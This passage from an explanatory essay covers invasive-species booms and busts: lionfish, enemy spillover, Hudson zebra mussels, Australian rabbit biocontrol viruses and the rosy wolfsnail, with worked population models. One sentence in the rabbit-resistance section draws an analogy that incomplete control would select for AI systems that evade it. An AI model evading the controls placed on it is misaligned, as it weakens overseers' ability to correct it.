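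By October 2018, young fish made up 17% of the Gulf catch, up from 12% in October 2014. Harris and colleagues thought this might be the start of a rebound. This is weak evidence, because the share of young fish can recover while their numbers stay low. If the lionfish population is a quarter of its former size, 17% of it is far fewer young fish than 12% of the original.

Later surveys haven't settled whether the bust lasted. *Rapid spatial expansion and population increase of invasive lionfish* (2021) reported stable or falling numbers in 2018 and 2019, based on separate trawl and video records. Researchers at a February 2024 workshop had no newer density figures, according to UF/IFAS's *Northwest Florida Regional Lionfish Workshop Notes* (2024). Divers suspected that lionfish were increasing again, and some of the fish still had sores.

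La Nación's *La estrategia de Florida para acabar con una especie invasora* (2026) reports that participants in Florida's annual removal contest caught a record 36,187 lionfish in 2026, over 5,000 more than the year before. The increase could reflect a recovery, but it could also reflect more divers or better hunting, and the count covers the whole state.

### When an invader's enemies attack native species

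Another advantage of the ants' parasite is that it doesn't seem to infect other species. In Science Friday's *An Unusual Fungus May Control Invasive Tawny Crazy Ants*, LeBrun said his team tested native ants living near infected crazy ants and found none with the disease. For lionfish, the risk to native fish is unknown because no one has identified what causes the sores.

Enemies that attack a wider range of species can spread from an invader to native species, as the parasites of introduced animals may do, which ecologists call enemy spillover. Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025), in *When the novelty wears off*, argue that spillover helps explain the success of many invasive plants. Fast-growing plants often put little into defence, so they support large numbers of insects and diseases. They can replace what they lose, unlike slower-growing native plants with the same enemies.

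They illustrate this with a model of a native plant and an invader that don't compete at all. The native has the higher carrying capacity and the invader has the higher growth rate. The simple equation used earlier for one invader can be extended to this case:

Native plant: dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − N₁/K₁) − aN₁P

Invader: dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − N₂/K₂) − aN₂P

Enemies: dP/dt = eaP(N₁ + N₂) − mP

Here e is the number of new enemies produced for each plant killed, and m is the enemies' death rate. For simplicity, the enemies attack both plants at the same rate, a. The number of enemies holds steady when N₁ + N₂ = m/(ea), which is just enough plants to feed them. So if the enemies persist, the total number of plants ends up the same with or without the invader, but the invader changes how many of them are native.

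If that total is 4,000 and a is 0.01, a native that grows at 0.5 per head per year and has a carrying capacity of 10,000 settles on its own at 4,000 plants, with 30 enemies. When an invader with a growth rate of 2 and a carrying capacity of 5,000 arrives, the enemies increase to about 49, the invader settles at about 3,780 plants, and the native falls to about 220. The enemies keep the invader about a quarter below the number it would otherwise have reached, and they reduce the native by about 94%.

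With these numbers, enemy accumulation makes the invasion worse for the native plant without causing a bust. Dickie and colleagues call such enemies the invader's "hidden allies". They cite experiments in which accumulated enemies held back invasive plants growing among their own kind, but had a neutral or even helpful effect on them when they competed with natives.

Spillover arises in the model from few assumptions, but this doesn't establish how common it is in nature. A native plant that resists the shared enemies better than the invader could gain an advantage. Dickie and colleagues also expect little spillover from scarce or slow-growing invaders, because these support too few enemies. They think spillover probably affects most widespread and abundant invasive plants, which have also had the most time to accumulate enemies.

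## Zebra mussels in the Hudson River: more predation, no decline

Infected crazy ant colonies probably collapsed because they couldn't raise enough young to replace the workers they lost. Zebra mussels in New York's Hudson River also began dying at a much higher rate later in their invasion, but they kept replacing their losses.

### The first years of the invasion

The zebra mussel (*Dreissena polymorpha*) is a small freshwater mussel from southeastern Europe and southwestern Asia that filters its food out of the water. Ships brought it to North America in their ballast water in the mid-1980s, and it appeared in the Hudson in May 1991. According to the Cary Institute's *Zebra Mussels and the Hudson River*, the mussels in the freshwater tidal river soon outweighed everything else there that feeds on other organisms or their remains, combined. They filtered as much water as that stretch of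 river holds every one to four days. The institute, an ecological research centre in New York State, had begun studying the river intensively several years before the mussels arrived, so its scientists knew what the river was like without them.

The early damage was severe. *Effects of an invasive bivalve on the zooplankton community* (Pace, Findlay and Fischer, 1998) cites an 80–90% fall in phytoplankton, the drifting algae at the base of the food web. Zooplankton, the small drifting animals that eat algae, fell by about half over the first decade, according to *Has the Hudson River fish community recovered from the zebra mussel invasion*. Fish in open water and near the shore changed in number, location and growth rate. *Long-term responses of native bivalves (Unionidae and Sphaeriidae) to a Dreissena invasion* (2018) found that by 2000 native mussels and clams had fallen to between 0 and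 35% of their earlier densities, depending on the species.

### More deaths

Native blue crabs started eating the zebra mussels early in the invasion. In the summer of 1992, mussels 2 to 3 cm long disappeared from part of the river near Catskill. Molloy, Powell and Ambrose attributed the loss to young blue crabs, based on field and laboratory evidence, in *Short-term Reduction of Adult Zebra Mussels, Dreissena polymorpha, in the Hudson River* (1994).

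Over the first 20 years of the invasion, the mussels' yearly mortality rose from 46% to more than 99%, according to the review by Strayer and colleagues. David Strayer, a freshwater ecologist at the Cary Institute who led much of the work on the Hudson, wrote that the crabs were eating many more mussels than before but that something else was also killing the mussels (Strayer, in *Zebra mussels losing their grip; Hudson River ecosystem rebounding*). Warm summers are another possible cause of the increase.

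### How the mussels made up their losses

A small calculation shows how a population can survive such heavy losses. Let N be the number of adults this year, s the share of them that survive until next year, and R the number of young per adult that join the adult population by then. Next year's number is:

N × (s + R)

The population stays level when s + R = 1.

Suppose a population of 1,000 adults stays the same size from year to year. If 46% die each year, 540 survive and 460 young have to replace the dead, or 0.46 per adult. If 99% die, 10 survive and 990 young are needed, or 0.99 per adult. Adult survival falls by a factor of more than 50, but each adult needs to produce only about twice as many young that survive to adulthood.

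That may be a small change for an animal that produces so many larvae. If each adult produced 100,000 larvae (an invented figure), the share that needed to survive to adulthood would rise from about five in a million to about ten in a million. Without this compensation, R would stay at 0.46, the population would shrink by 53% a year, and the 1,000 mussels would be gone in about ten years.

When crabs eat adult mussels, more young may survive to join the population. Strayer, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *Long‐term variability and density dependence in Hudson River Dreissena populations*, found evidence that crowding reduces the number of young that join the population, and that adults interact strongly with larvae. Adults might filter larvae out of the water or eat the food the larvae need.

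The equation also shows why killing adults is a poor way to cause a bust. Even if every adult died right after breeding, an average of one offspring per adult surviving to breed would keep the population stable. Enemies are more likely to reduce the population if they kill mussels before those mussels can breed or stop larvae from settling.

### Whether the numbers really held

*Long-term changes in a population of an invasive bivalve and its effects* (Strayer, Cid and Malcom 2010) suggested that the mussel population might have shrunk. But the boom-bust review by Strayer and other colleagues (2017) concluded that the rise in mortality had not affected the number of mussels. The 2020 study used a 27-year record and found no long-term trend in the number of adults.

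The uncertainty is understandable, because the number of mussels varied about a hundredfold between years. It rose and fell in cycles of two to five years as eight unusually large generations appeared and died off. These cycles came from differences in how many young joined the population each year rather than in survival. A plausible explanation is that a large generation of adults suppresses the larvae until enough adults die for another large generation to establish itself.

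These swings could hide a modest decline. If 460 young joined the population every year, however many adults there were, a rise in yearly mortality from 46% to 99% would lower the stable population from 1,000 to about 465. A fall of just over half would be hard to detect in 27 years of counts that vary a hundredfold. So the record is good evidence against a collapse, but weaker evidence that the average number of mussels stayed exactly the same.

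### Smaller mussels and a partial recovery

The mussels in the river did become smaller. Their shells grew about as fast as before, but few mussels lived long enough to get big. In a steady population where 54% of adults survive each year, about 16% will have been adults for at least three years. If only 1% survive, that share is one in a million.

Small mussels filter less water than large ones. Strayer and colleagues report that the population's total filtration rate had fallen by 82% by 2010. If the number of mussels was unchanged, the average mussel was filtering less than a fifth as much water as before.

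Smaller mussels may also eat less of the larger plankton. In the American Museum of Natural History's *New Surprises from an Old Foe, the Zebra Mussel*, the ecologist Stuart Findlay said that "smaller mussels eat smaller food". The larger zooplankton increased sharply around 2005, when the mussels researchers collected were much younger than before.

Animals living on the deep riverbed recovered as well. Estimates of their initial decline include a loss of about half of their total weight and a drop of 80–99% in their density. After about eight years they began to increase, and by 2010 they were approaching their old densities. Animals on the shallow riverbed had not suffered the same decline.

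The shift to smaller mussels can't easily explain the whole recovery. Native mussels were already improving around 2000, when phytoplankton was still scarce and about five years before researchers noticed the shift. One of the native species improved after Strayer had held a live one and wondered whether it was the last he would ever see.

### Fewer invaders and less harm

The Hudson's mussels did less damage without becoming noticeably scarcer. Between 1993 and 2013, a straight-line relationship with mussel density explained less than 1% of the variation in the mussels' effect on zooplankton (r² < 0.01), according to the review by Strayer and colleagues.

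The number of mussels can still matter. The comparison left out the years before the invasion, when there were no mussels and no effects. It also measured density, which counts a large mussel and a small one equally. In *Long‐term research reveals multiple relationships between the abundance and impacts*, Strayer, Solomon and colleagues (2018) looked at a wider set of effects in the Hudson and found that most depended on abundance. Taking the mussels' body size and filtration rate into account often improved predictions of these effects substantially. The researchers found only slight evidence that the river was becoming more resistant to the mussels.

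Most of these effects followed a curve called a negative exponential, in which the first mussels do the most damage and each additional one does less. Strayer (2020), in *Non-native species have multiple abundance–impact curves*, used this kind of curve to model phytoplankton in lakes:

share of phytoplankton remaining = 0.2 + 0.8 × e^(−0.0347F)

Here F is the percentage of the water that the mussels filter each day. If they filter 100% a day, about 22% of the phytoplankton remains. Halving the number of mussels without changing their sizes cuts F to 50%, but raises the remaining phytoplankton only to about 34%. An 82% fall in filtration, as in the Hudson, raises it to about 63%. The formula is approximate and doesn't predict what happened in the Hudson, but it shows why phytoplankton may recover little after a moderate fall in a dense mussel population.

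Some effects also outlast the mussels that caused them. Empty shells pile up on the bottom, where they change the chemistry of the sediment and the habitat of the animals living there. Strayer estimated that about 5% of the shells dissolve per year in a lake with hard water. At that rate, half the shells would still be there 14 years after every mussel died. In a river with moderately hard water, half would be gone in about four months. How long these effects last after a bust could therefore vary widely from place to place.

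The Hudson's partial recovery may not last. If whatever is killing the adult mussels became less common, the mussels could grow large again, and the river might lose much of what it had regained. Strayer also objected to treating the invasion as a minor problem just because its effects had started to fade. The mussels had caused large ecological changes and economic damage for 20 years, and he thought nobody would dismiss the same harm from an industrial polluter.

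### Replacement by the quagga mussel

The quagga mussel (*Dreissena rostriformis*), a close relative, can reduce zebra mussels far more than the crabs did, and has replaced them in many lakes. Zebra mussels spread more easily, so they often arrive first and boom, until quagga mussels arrive a few years later and displace them. Ecologists call this over-invasion and have also seen it in plants, insects, crustaceans and rats.

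The quagga mussel is a competitor rather than an enemy, because it doesn't eat or infect zebra mussels. The difference matters for native species because a crab that eats a zebra mussel removes a filter-feeder from the water, while a quagga mussel that displaces one takes over its feeding.

Counting only one species can mislead. In much of the Great Lakes, quagga mussels largely replaced zebra mussels, and the total number of invasive mussels rose. Suppose a lake has 1,000 zebra mussels, and quagga mussels arrive and reduce them to 100 but reach 3,000 themselves. A survey of zebra mussels alone would record a 90% bust, even though the total number of invasive mussels had more than tripled. If both species filtered equally fast, the pressure on plankton would also more than triple.

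Quagga mussels have been slow to take over in the Hudson. *Species Regional Summary*, an entry in NEMESIS, a database of non-native species, dates their first record in the river's watershed to 2005, at Crescent on the Mohawk, a tributary. They appeared in the freshwater tidal Hudson in 2008, after researchers had noticed that the zebra mussels were getting smaller, so quagga mussels can't have started that change.

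Quagga mussels still made up less than 10% of the combined zebra and quagga mussel population at the end of the 27-year record, about a decade after they arrived. Strayer and colleagues concluded that ecologists still don't adequately understand what controls either species. If quagga mussels do take over, the Hudson's zebra mussels could finally go bust while total filtering increases.

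## Rabbits in Australia: introduced viruses and evolved resistance

The Hudson's zebra mussels withstood heavy predation by breeding quickly enough to replace those that died. European rabbits (*Oryctolagus cuniculus*) in Australia also breed quickly, but they evolved resistance as well when people introduced lethal viruses to control them. Scientists had kept samples of the first virus, so they could measure how both the virus and the rabbits changed.

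### Ninety years without an effective enemy

Domestic rabbits came to Australia with the first European settlers in 1788 and spread only locally. The invasion began at Christmas 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin released about two dozen wild rabbits near Geelong, according to Infobae's *El día que la nostalgia por la cacería convirtió a los conejos* (2026). He wanted something to hunt and thought a few rabbits could do no harm. Within 70 years, rabbits had spread across 70% of the continent, the fastest known invasion by a mammal, according to *Rabbit Biocontrol* by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Western Australia started building huge fences in 1901, but the rabbits got past them, and trapping, poisoning and shooting didn't stop them either.

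CSIRO estimates that there were 600 million rabbits in 1950. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) gives a more cautious estimate of probably hundreds of millions and possibly ten times as many.

Myxoma virus, which finally reduced the rabbits, was new to them rather than an enemy they had left behind in Europe. It comes from the tapeti, a South American forest rabbit, in which it causes a harmless skin tumour. Mosquitoes carry it between animals on their mouthparts. European rabbits had no evolved defence against it, and in them it causes myxomatosis, a disease that swells the head and eyelids and usually kills.

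People had suggested using myxoma virus against rabbits as early as 1918, but it didn't spread widely until three decades later. Field trials in the 1930s failed, partly because they took place in dry country without mosquitoes. Researchers tried again at five sites in the Murray Valley in 1950, and the virus seemed to die out. Then in December it reappeared and spread across much of southeastern Australia, helped by floods that let mosquitoes breed in normally dry places.

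Rabbit numbers fell by more than 90%, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023). Nobody measured the first crash across the whole affected area, but observers recorded local losses of 99% to 100%.

### Why the deadliest strain lost

The strain released in 1950 killed about 99.8% of the rabbits it infected. To see whether this changed, the virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected viruses from the field and gave each one to a few laboratory rabbits, usually five or six. These rabbits had no inherited resistance, so any change in the death rate came from the virus. The researchers sorted the viruses into grades of virulence, meaning how severe a disease they cause:

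| Grade | Infected laboratory rabbits that die | Average survival time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 13 days or less |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3A | 90–95% | 17–22 days |
| 3B | 70–90% | 23–29 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | Under 50% | Not determined |

According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly weaker strains had taken over within two years, even though people kept releasing highly virulent virus. The new strains still killed at least 90% of infected rabbits. Grade 3 viruses then became the most common and stayed so for about 30 years.

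A virus that kills too quickly spreads less because a dead rabbit soon stops infecting mosquitoes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rabbit becomes infectious on day 8 and that mosquitoes then carry the virus to one new rabbit every two days. A strain that kills on day 12 infects 2 more rabbits, while one that kills on day 22 infects 7. Once half the rabbits are dead or immune, those figures drop to 1 and 3.5, so cases of the faster-killing strain stop growing while the slower one still spreads fast.

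A virus doesn't inevitably become harmless. In experiments, mosquitoes spread grade 4 virus best and grade 5, the mildest, poorly, probably because the rabbits' immune systems quickly controlled it. When fleas carried the virus, the best sources of infection were rabbits that stayed ill for several weeks and then died.

Natural selection favoured virus strains that spread well between rabbits over the lethal ones farmers wanted. When researchers released the highly lethal Lausanne strain, the field strains outcompeted it.

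### How the rabbits became resistant

The rabbits were also changing. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers took rabbits without immunity from each new generation and infected them with KM13, a field strain from 1952. Over seven yearly outbreaks, the share that died fell from 90% to 26%. The strain was the same each time and these rabbits had no immunity from an earlier infection, so inherited resistance is the likely explanation. Resistant rabbits still caught the disease, but they were less ill and more of them recovered.

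Control that spares some animals favours resistant ones because they are more likely to survive. Suppose 100 rabbits in a population of 10,000 have an inherited trait that cuts their risk of dying in an outbreak from 90% to 50%. After one outbreak, 990 ordinary rabbits and 50 resistant ones are left, so the resistant share rises from 1% to nearly 5%. If young rabbits have the same resistance as their parents and every rabbit catches the disease each year, more than half are resistant after three outbreaks. The claim that incomplete control would select for evasive AI rests on the same logic.

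A deadlier virus can slow the evolution of resistance if it misses part of the population. Suppose half the rabbits never catch the disease. With the death rates above, 55% of ordinary rabbits and 75% of resistant ones survive, so resistance is a large advantage. If the virus instead kills 99.8% of infected ordinary rabbits and 99% of infected resistant ones, the overall survival rates are 50.1% and 50.5%. Nearly all the survivors are rabbits that never caught the disease, so resistance hardly spreads. J. M. Rendel made a similar argument in 1971, when Australians were introducing European rabbit fleas to spread myxoma virus more effectively.

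Cooke and colleagues used Rendel's method to put 37 trials from 1950 to 1995 on one scale, measured in standard deviations. Average resistance rose by 2.37 standard deviations in the first ten years. A change of that size would reduce the death rate from KM13, a weakened strain, from 88% to about 12%, but would reduce the death rate from the strain that started the epidemic only from almost 100% to about 85%.

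Resistance then levelled off for 10 to 15 years, even though the virus was still killing rabbits. One reason may be that rabbit numbers had recovered and food was short. In the late 1960s, a fifth of the older juvenile rabbits at Lake Urana caught the disease and recovered but died soon afterwards, apparently of hunger. Resistance rose sharply again once the fleas had spread widely, by about 1975. The fleas could spread the virus to young rabbits in winter, when cold made the disease deadlier. Rabbit numbers fell a second time before recovering.

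Researchers used deadlier strains as resistance increased, so the effect of time is hard to separate from the effect of the strain. But rabbit counts rose and fell roughly in line with the estimates. Cooke and colleagues argue that this stepwise pattern doesn't fit a simple arms race, in which each gain by the rabbits leads to a gain by the virus and vice versa. Insects, crowding and food also mattered.

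A second release, in Europe, makes the Australian result more convincing. In 1952 a French landowner injected two wild rabbits with the Lausanne strain. It spread across western Europe, and Britain's wild rabbits declined by an estimated 99%. Weaker viruses and resistant rabbits emerged in Europe too, despite the different climate and insects. Resistance developed more slowly in Britain, where fleas were the main carriers from the start, as expected from Rendel's argument.

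### Later changes in the virus

Myxoma virus eventually stopped getting milder. By 1981, nearly 36% of the British viruses tested were grade 2, and *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* suggests that resistance in rabbits probably selected for more virulent strains. Resistant rabbits may recover too quickly from a strain that kills ordinary rabbits in three weeks, so a more virulent strain can spread better. Tests on a few Australian viruses from the 1990s found some of grade 1 and others of grades 4 and 5.

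*Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes viruses collected between 2012 and 2015, all of which could kill laboratory rabbits suddenly, with few of the usual signs of myxomatosis. Bacteria spread through the rabbits' organs without causing inflammation. The researchers propose that selection favoured viruses that suppress inflammation in the skin, because this lets them multiply there for longer and reach more insects. If so, the severe disease may be a side effect of better transmission.

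Cooke and colleagues reported in 2023 that nobody had measured wild rabbits' resistance to myxomatosis for almost 30 years, so it is unknown whether that resistance has kept pace with the virus.

### A second virus and its successors

Rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (RHDV) destroys the liver and kills about 90% of susceptible adult rabbits. Scientists identified it in domestic rabbits in China in 1984, and in 1995 CSIRO was testing it in quarantine on Wardang Island, off South Australia. It escaped to the mainland that October, before the trials were finished, according to Infobae's *La increíble historia de James Woodford* (2026). Australia's earlier great rabbit epidemic had also begun unplanned.

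O'Brien (2026), in *Parks overrun with rabbits*, reports that myxoma virus and RHDV each quickly reduced rabbit populations by more than 90%. RHDV killed 98% of rabbits in arid areas, according to Farmonline's *The $86-billion bunny bounty*, but in the southeast a harmless related virus gave rabbits partial protection.

Rabbits developed genetic resistance to RHDV as well. In Hattah-Kulkyne National Park in Victoria, where the virus had once been very effective, researchers found an unusually high share of rabbits with a blood-group type that it binds to poorly. *Histo-Blood Group Antigens Act as Attachment Factors of Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease Virus* treats this as a sign of selection for resistance. Rabbits also acquire immunity through infection. Those infected before they are ten weeks old usually survive and stay immune for life, so releasing the virus in the breeding season effectively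 vaccinates them. Farmonline's *Rabbit biocontrol funding missing from budget* cites University of New South Wales research that found 74% of releases in Australia had happened at the wrong time.

The next effective virus, RHDV2, arrived without a planned release. It emerged in Europe in 2010, and researchers first detected it in Australia in May 2015, though it had probably been there for 6 to 18 months. It can kill very young rabbits and those immune to the earlier virus, and it became the dominant strain within 18 months. Ramsey, Patel and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Sustained Impact of RHDV2 on Wild Rabbit Populations across Australia* that it reduced rabbit numbers by an average of 60% at 18 sites by 2018. At the six sites they monitored until 2022, the average reduction was 64%, although at one of them the data were also consistent with no reduction. They expect rabbits to recover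 eventually, as they did from the earlier viruses.

RHDV2 also largely replaced the older RHDV. By the end of the study, fewer than 3% of adult rabbits had antibodies to the older virus. A new enemy that replaces an existing one may therefore reduce the population less than one would expect from the death rate it causes.

In 2017, when RHDV2 was already widespread, Australia released K5, a Korean strain of the original virus. *The impact of RHDV-K5 on rabbit populations in Australia* reports that rabbit numbers fell by an average of 34% over a month at 219 sites monitored by volunteers. At 22 professionally monitored sites, however, numbers changed by similar amounts whether or not anyone had released K5. The professional counts are better evidence because they included sites where nobody released K5, and because volunteers' counts can be unreliable.

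A later trial of K5 in South Australia was also disappointing. Two weeks after the release, rabbit numbers had risen by an average of 65.5%, much as they had at untreated sites. *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release* suggests that many of the rabbits were already immune or too young to die from the virus. K5 did establish itself in Western Australia, according to *Utilizing Molecular Epidemiology and Citizen Science for the Surveillance of Lagoviruses*.

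### Benefits that outlasted the first crash

Rabbits recovered after each virus, but not to their old numbers. Kerr and colleagues cite estimates that in the early 1990s, four decades after the release of myxoma virus and before RHDV arrived, there were perhaps 5% as many rabbits as before the release in farming areas and 25% as many in the drier rangelands. Farmonline reports a smaller decline, from 600 million in the 1940s to about 300 million in 1995. The early totals are too uncertain to resolve the difference, but even halving the population for four decades is a large benefit.

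CSIRO's *Rabbit Control* puts the annual cost of rabbits to agriculture at about A$200 million, down from nearly A$2 billion before biological control. *Primary producers and threatened species get big lift from rabbit biocontrol* (2022) estimates the savings at A$81.8 billion over 60 years. That estimate comes from the Centre for Invasive Species Solutions, which helps develop new rabbit controls and has an interest in showing they are worthwhile. The same release reports that native vegetation recovered and that feral cats and foxes, which eat rabbits, declined sharply. Small desert mammals such as the dusky hopping-mouse became 365% more abundant after RHDV arrived. Good rains may have contributed, but less competition for food and fewer predators would also help explain the increase.

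Even a successful virus can leave far too many rabbits for some plants to recover. The Conversation's *Don't underestimate rabbits* reports that one rabbit in two hectares can destroy every sheoak seedling. A virus that kills 95% of a population of ten rabbits per hectare leaves that many. In such places people have to destroy warrens as well. David Lord, a grazier near Broken Hill, bulldozed about 28,000 warrens in 2002 and 2003 and saw vegetation return during a drought. Rabbits on his land were increasing again by 2022.

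### Replacing enemies as they wear out

Australia now plans for its rabbit control viruses to lose effectiveness. Heidi Kleinert, the national feral rabbit management coordinator, says the country should ideally release a new control agent every 10 to 15 years (Smith 2026, *Feral rabbit numbers are booming, so do myxomatosis and calicivirus still work*). It has not come close to that schedule. RHDV came 45 years after myxoma virus, and the most effective agent since then arrived by accident.

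New rabbit controls take time to fund and approve. Andreas Glanznig, then head of the Centre for Invasive Species Solutions, said in 2022 that regulatory and policy approvals could take about three years after the scientific work was done. In February 2026, the Invasive Species Council asked for A$15 million over five years for new rabbit controls in its *Federal Budget submission 2026–27*. The government has since put A$2.6 million into an A$4 million partnership, which ministers Collins and Ayres announced in *New national partnership to strengthen rabbit biocontrol*. In the first phase, the partners will look for promising new variants of RHDV and plan for the approvals, but they won't release anything.

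Australia has an estimated 200 million rabbits. Orange City Life's *Australia failing to bring rabbits under control* describes a national report card that found overall numbers largely unchanged over five years, with increases in Victoria, Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory. Resistance may partly explain those increases, but several good breeding years in a row have also helped the rabbits.

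## The rosy wolfsnail and the cane toad: control agents that became invaders

Biological control agents are enemies that people release to reduce a pest. Australia's rabbit viruses attack little besides rabbits, but other agents have had much broader effects, notoriously the rosy wolfsnail and the cane toad. Neither clearly controlled its target, and both became invaders that killed large numbers of native animals.

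### A snail to eat snails

The giant African snail (*Lissachatina fulica*) reached Hawaii in 1936. By the 1950s there were an estimated 60 to 80 per square metre in wet lowland parts of Oahu. Officials decided that chemicals would cost too much and turned to natural enemies. The search for such enemies had begun in 1947, according to *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs*. Hawaii eventually released more than ten species of predatory snail, and at least three became established.

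The most damaging was the rosy wolfsnail (*Euglandina rosea*), which biologists now know to be at least two similar species. It comes from the southeastern United States and eats most kinds of snail it finds. It hunts by following their slime trails along the ground and several metres up trees.

Hawaiian officials released 616 wolfsnails on Oahu in 1955. Within three years, collectors had gathered 12,000 from the release areas to start new populations on Oahu, on other Hawaiian islands and overseas. By 1993, people had taken the wolfsnail to 27 island groups and mainland countries. Snail specialists had warned from the beginning that it would attack native species. By 1969 there was good reason to call the programme an ecological disaster, but the releases continued for another 24 years.

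### The loss of the *Partula* tree snails

The best-documented damage is in the Society Islands of French Polynesia, home of the small *Partula* tree snails. Gerlach (2026), in *Extinction accounts*, counts 51 species there, nearly every one found on only a single island. The snails ate decaying plants and the film of algae and fungi on leaves, and in places there were 20 per square metre.

*Partula* snails had already survived heavy collecting. Islanders made necklaces from about 250 shells each, and in the early twentieth century the biologist Henry Crampton took around 400,000 partulids, the family that includes *Partula*, from across the islands. Later biologists found no sign that his collecting had reduced their populations. The necklace makers took only adults, which left the young to replace them, and most collecting was local. Wolfsnails, by contrast, ate *Partula* of every age and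 spread everywhere.

People released the wolfsnail on Tahiti in 1974 and on the neighbouring island of Moorea in 1977. *The Extinction of Endemic Species by a Program of Biological Control* (Clarke, Murray and Johnson, 1984) reported that the wolfsnail was spreading across Moorea at about 1.2 km a year. One *Partula* species was already extinct in the wild, and the paper predicted that the wolfsnail would eliminate the rest by 1986 or 1987, with one possible exception. In 1986 surveyors found *Partula* in only one valley, which the wolfsnails had not yet reached. Six months later those snails were gone too. The accurate forecast gave biologists time to take some snails into captivity, but nobody had a way to stop the wolfsnail.

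The invasion eliminated at least 39 of the 51 species in the wild. *Moorean tree snail survival revisited* gives an older total of 57 *Partula* species for the same islands. The count depends on how taxonomists divide the species, but the wolfsnail eliminated most of them by either count.

The evidence against the wolfsnail is much stronger than for most suspected enemies in invasion biology, because the wolfsnail reached different islands at different times and the losses followed its arrival. On Huahine, *Partula* tree snails were still abundant in 1991, when the island had no wolfsnails. By 1994 the wolfsnails had arrived and the tree snails had almost disappeared. On Raiatea, tree snails vanished from valleys within about two years of the wolfsnails' arrival. On Moorea, conservationists accidentally ran an experiment when they put captive-bred *Partula* behind a barrier in natural forest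 and the barrier failed. Wolfsnails got in, and the whole population died.

Gerlach calculated how quickly the wolfsnails could have done this. In 1992 Raiatea had about 3,000 wolfsnails per hectare, enough to eat at least 45,450 *Partula* per hectare in a year. Even at their densest, the tree snails had numbered fewer than 37,000 per hectare. The comparison leaves out births, so it probably overstates the speed a little, but it fits what the surveyors saw.

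Native snail losses were worst among Pacific tree snails that had few defences and bred slowly. One Hawaiian species takes three to five years to mature and then has about seven young a year. Biologists have found no clear declines due to the wolfsnail on islands in the western Indian Ocean, where the native snails evolved alongside predatory ones and tend to breed faster. In Samoa, some tree snails were declining before any wolfsnails arrived, probably because people had damaged their habitat.

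### Why a slow-breeding native dies first

The equation used earlier for an invader and its enemies shows why slow breeding matters. A population disappears when its enemies' attack rate times their number, aP, stays at or above the population's growth rate, r. Suppose a native snail population grows by 0.2 per head per year when it has plenty of room, a pest snail population grows by 2, and each predator kills 1% of each population per year. Twenty predators would then wipe out the native snails but leave the pest at 90% of the number it would reach without them.

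The fast-breeding species keeps the enemies numerous while the slow-breeding one declines, as in Dickie and colleagues' model of plants with shared enemies. But in this case, people introduced the enemy, and they did so where there was already a huge supply of alternative food.

The size of Raiatea's tree snails may have made them more vulnerable to the wolfsnail. Gerlach reports that wolfsnails hunt most efficiently when their prey has a shell between 4.5 and 25 mm long. Nearly all the tree snails were in that range for life, whereas giant African snails outgrow it.

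### Whether the wolfsnail controlled its target

Giant African snails declined on many islands after people released wolfsnails, and officials counted this as success. Cowie concluded in *Can snails ever be effective and safe biocontrol agents?* that nobody had shown that wolfsnails controlled the giant African snails. Most of the evidence was counts or impressions from places with wolfsnails, with no comparison to similar places without them.

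Where comparisons are possible, they usually suggest that the wolfsnail did not cause the giant African snail's decline. On Moorea, the giant African snail population collapsed in 1978, a year after the wolfsnail's release, but it collapsed just as much in areas the wolfsnails had not reached. On Huahine, it declined before they arrived. On Aguiguan, in the Mariana Islands, the estimated population fell from 1.1 million to 37,600 over two years in the early 1950s. People credited another introduced predatory snail, but observers had reported mass deaths of giant African snails in the Marianas before anyone released a predator there.

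False successes are likely because officials usually release a control agent when a pest is at its worst, which is also when a boom-bust population is about to fall. Suppose a snail booms and then collapses by itself on 20 islands, and officials release a predator on ten of them at the peak. The snail will decline on all ten, an apparent success rate of 100%. Officials could tell that the predator did nothing only by comparing those islands with the other ten, where the snail declined too.

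The cause of the declines is unknown. Some biologists suspect a disease that leaves pale sores on the snails' skin. Researchers found the bacterium *Aeromonas hydrophila* in the sores, but it lives almost everywhere and may have infected snails that were already ill. The giant African snail may be another invader that declined because of disease, but the evidence is much weaker than for tawny crazy ants.

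The best hint that a predator helped comes from a different animal, the New Guinea flatworm (*Platydemus manokwari*). Giant African snails declined after 1985 on two of Japan's Ogasawara Islands. On Chichijima, which has the flatworm, they stayed at 8% of their peak, while on Hahajima, which doesn't, they had recovered to 38% by 2001. This is weak evidence because the islands may differ in many other ways. Biologists also believe that the flatworm caused the extinction of 16 of Chichijima's 25 native land snail species, so any success against the giant African snails would have come with serious harm to native ones.

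In Hawaii, the wolfsnail now does much of its hunting where its intended target, the giant African snail, is absent. Giant African snails live almost entirely below 500 metres, but wolfsnails have spread to the high forests on Oahu and Kauai where many of the remaining native snails live.

### The wolfsnail's own bust

The wolfsnail also went through a boom and bust. In 1991 one valley on Raiatea had up to 4,000 wolfsnails per hectare, but by 2004 they were rare in every valley on the island. In 2017 surveyors found only old shells on Huahine and three other islands. The obvious explanation is that the wolfsnails ran out of prey, although they also get the pale sores seen in giant African snails.

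This decline has helped the few remaining tree snails. Since 2004, biologists have found scattered populations in 35 valleys on Tahiti and 11 on Moorea. Some of the surviving species breed unusually fast for tree snails, and others live high in the canopy or on cool mountains where wolfsnails are scarce. Many of the populations disappear from one spot and turn up in another. Gerlach thinks this scattered pattern protects them, because a local surge of wolfsnails no longer reaches every group at once.

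One lost species, *Partula tohiveana*, has also returned. It was once down to four snails, but zoos bred enough to release on Moorea, where conservationists then found adults born in the wild. RZSS's *Once thought lost, a rare snail returns* (2025) reports that the species has moved from "Extinct in the Wild" to "Critically Endangered" on the international Red List. *Re-establishment of Partula tohiveana tree snails in French Polynesia* (Gerlach, Aberdeen and colleagues, 2026) puts its absence at 40 years. The recovery took a large effort, with over 6,000 snails released in a single year, according to the University of Cambridge.

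Ten of the lost species were in the breeding programme. For species that nobody had taken into captivity, the wolfsnail's bust came too late.

### The cane toad in Australia

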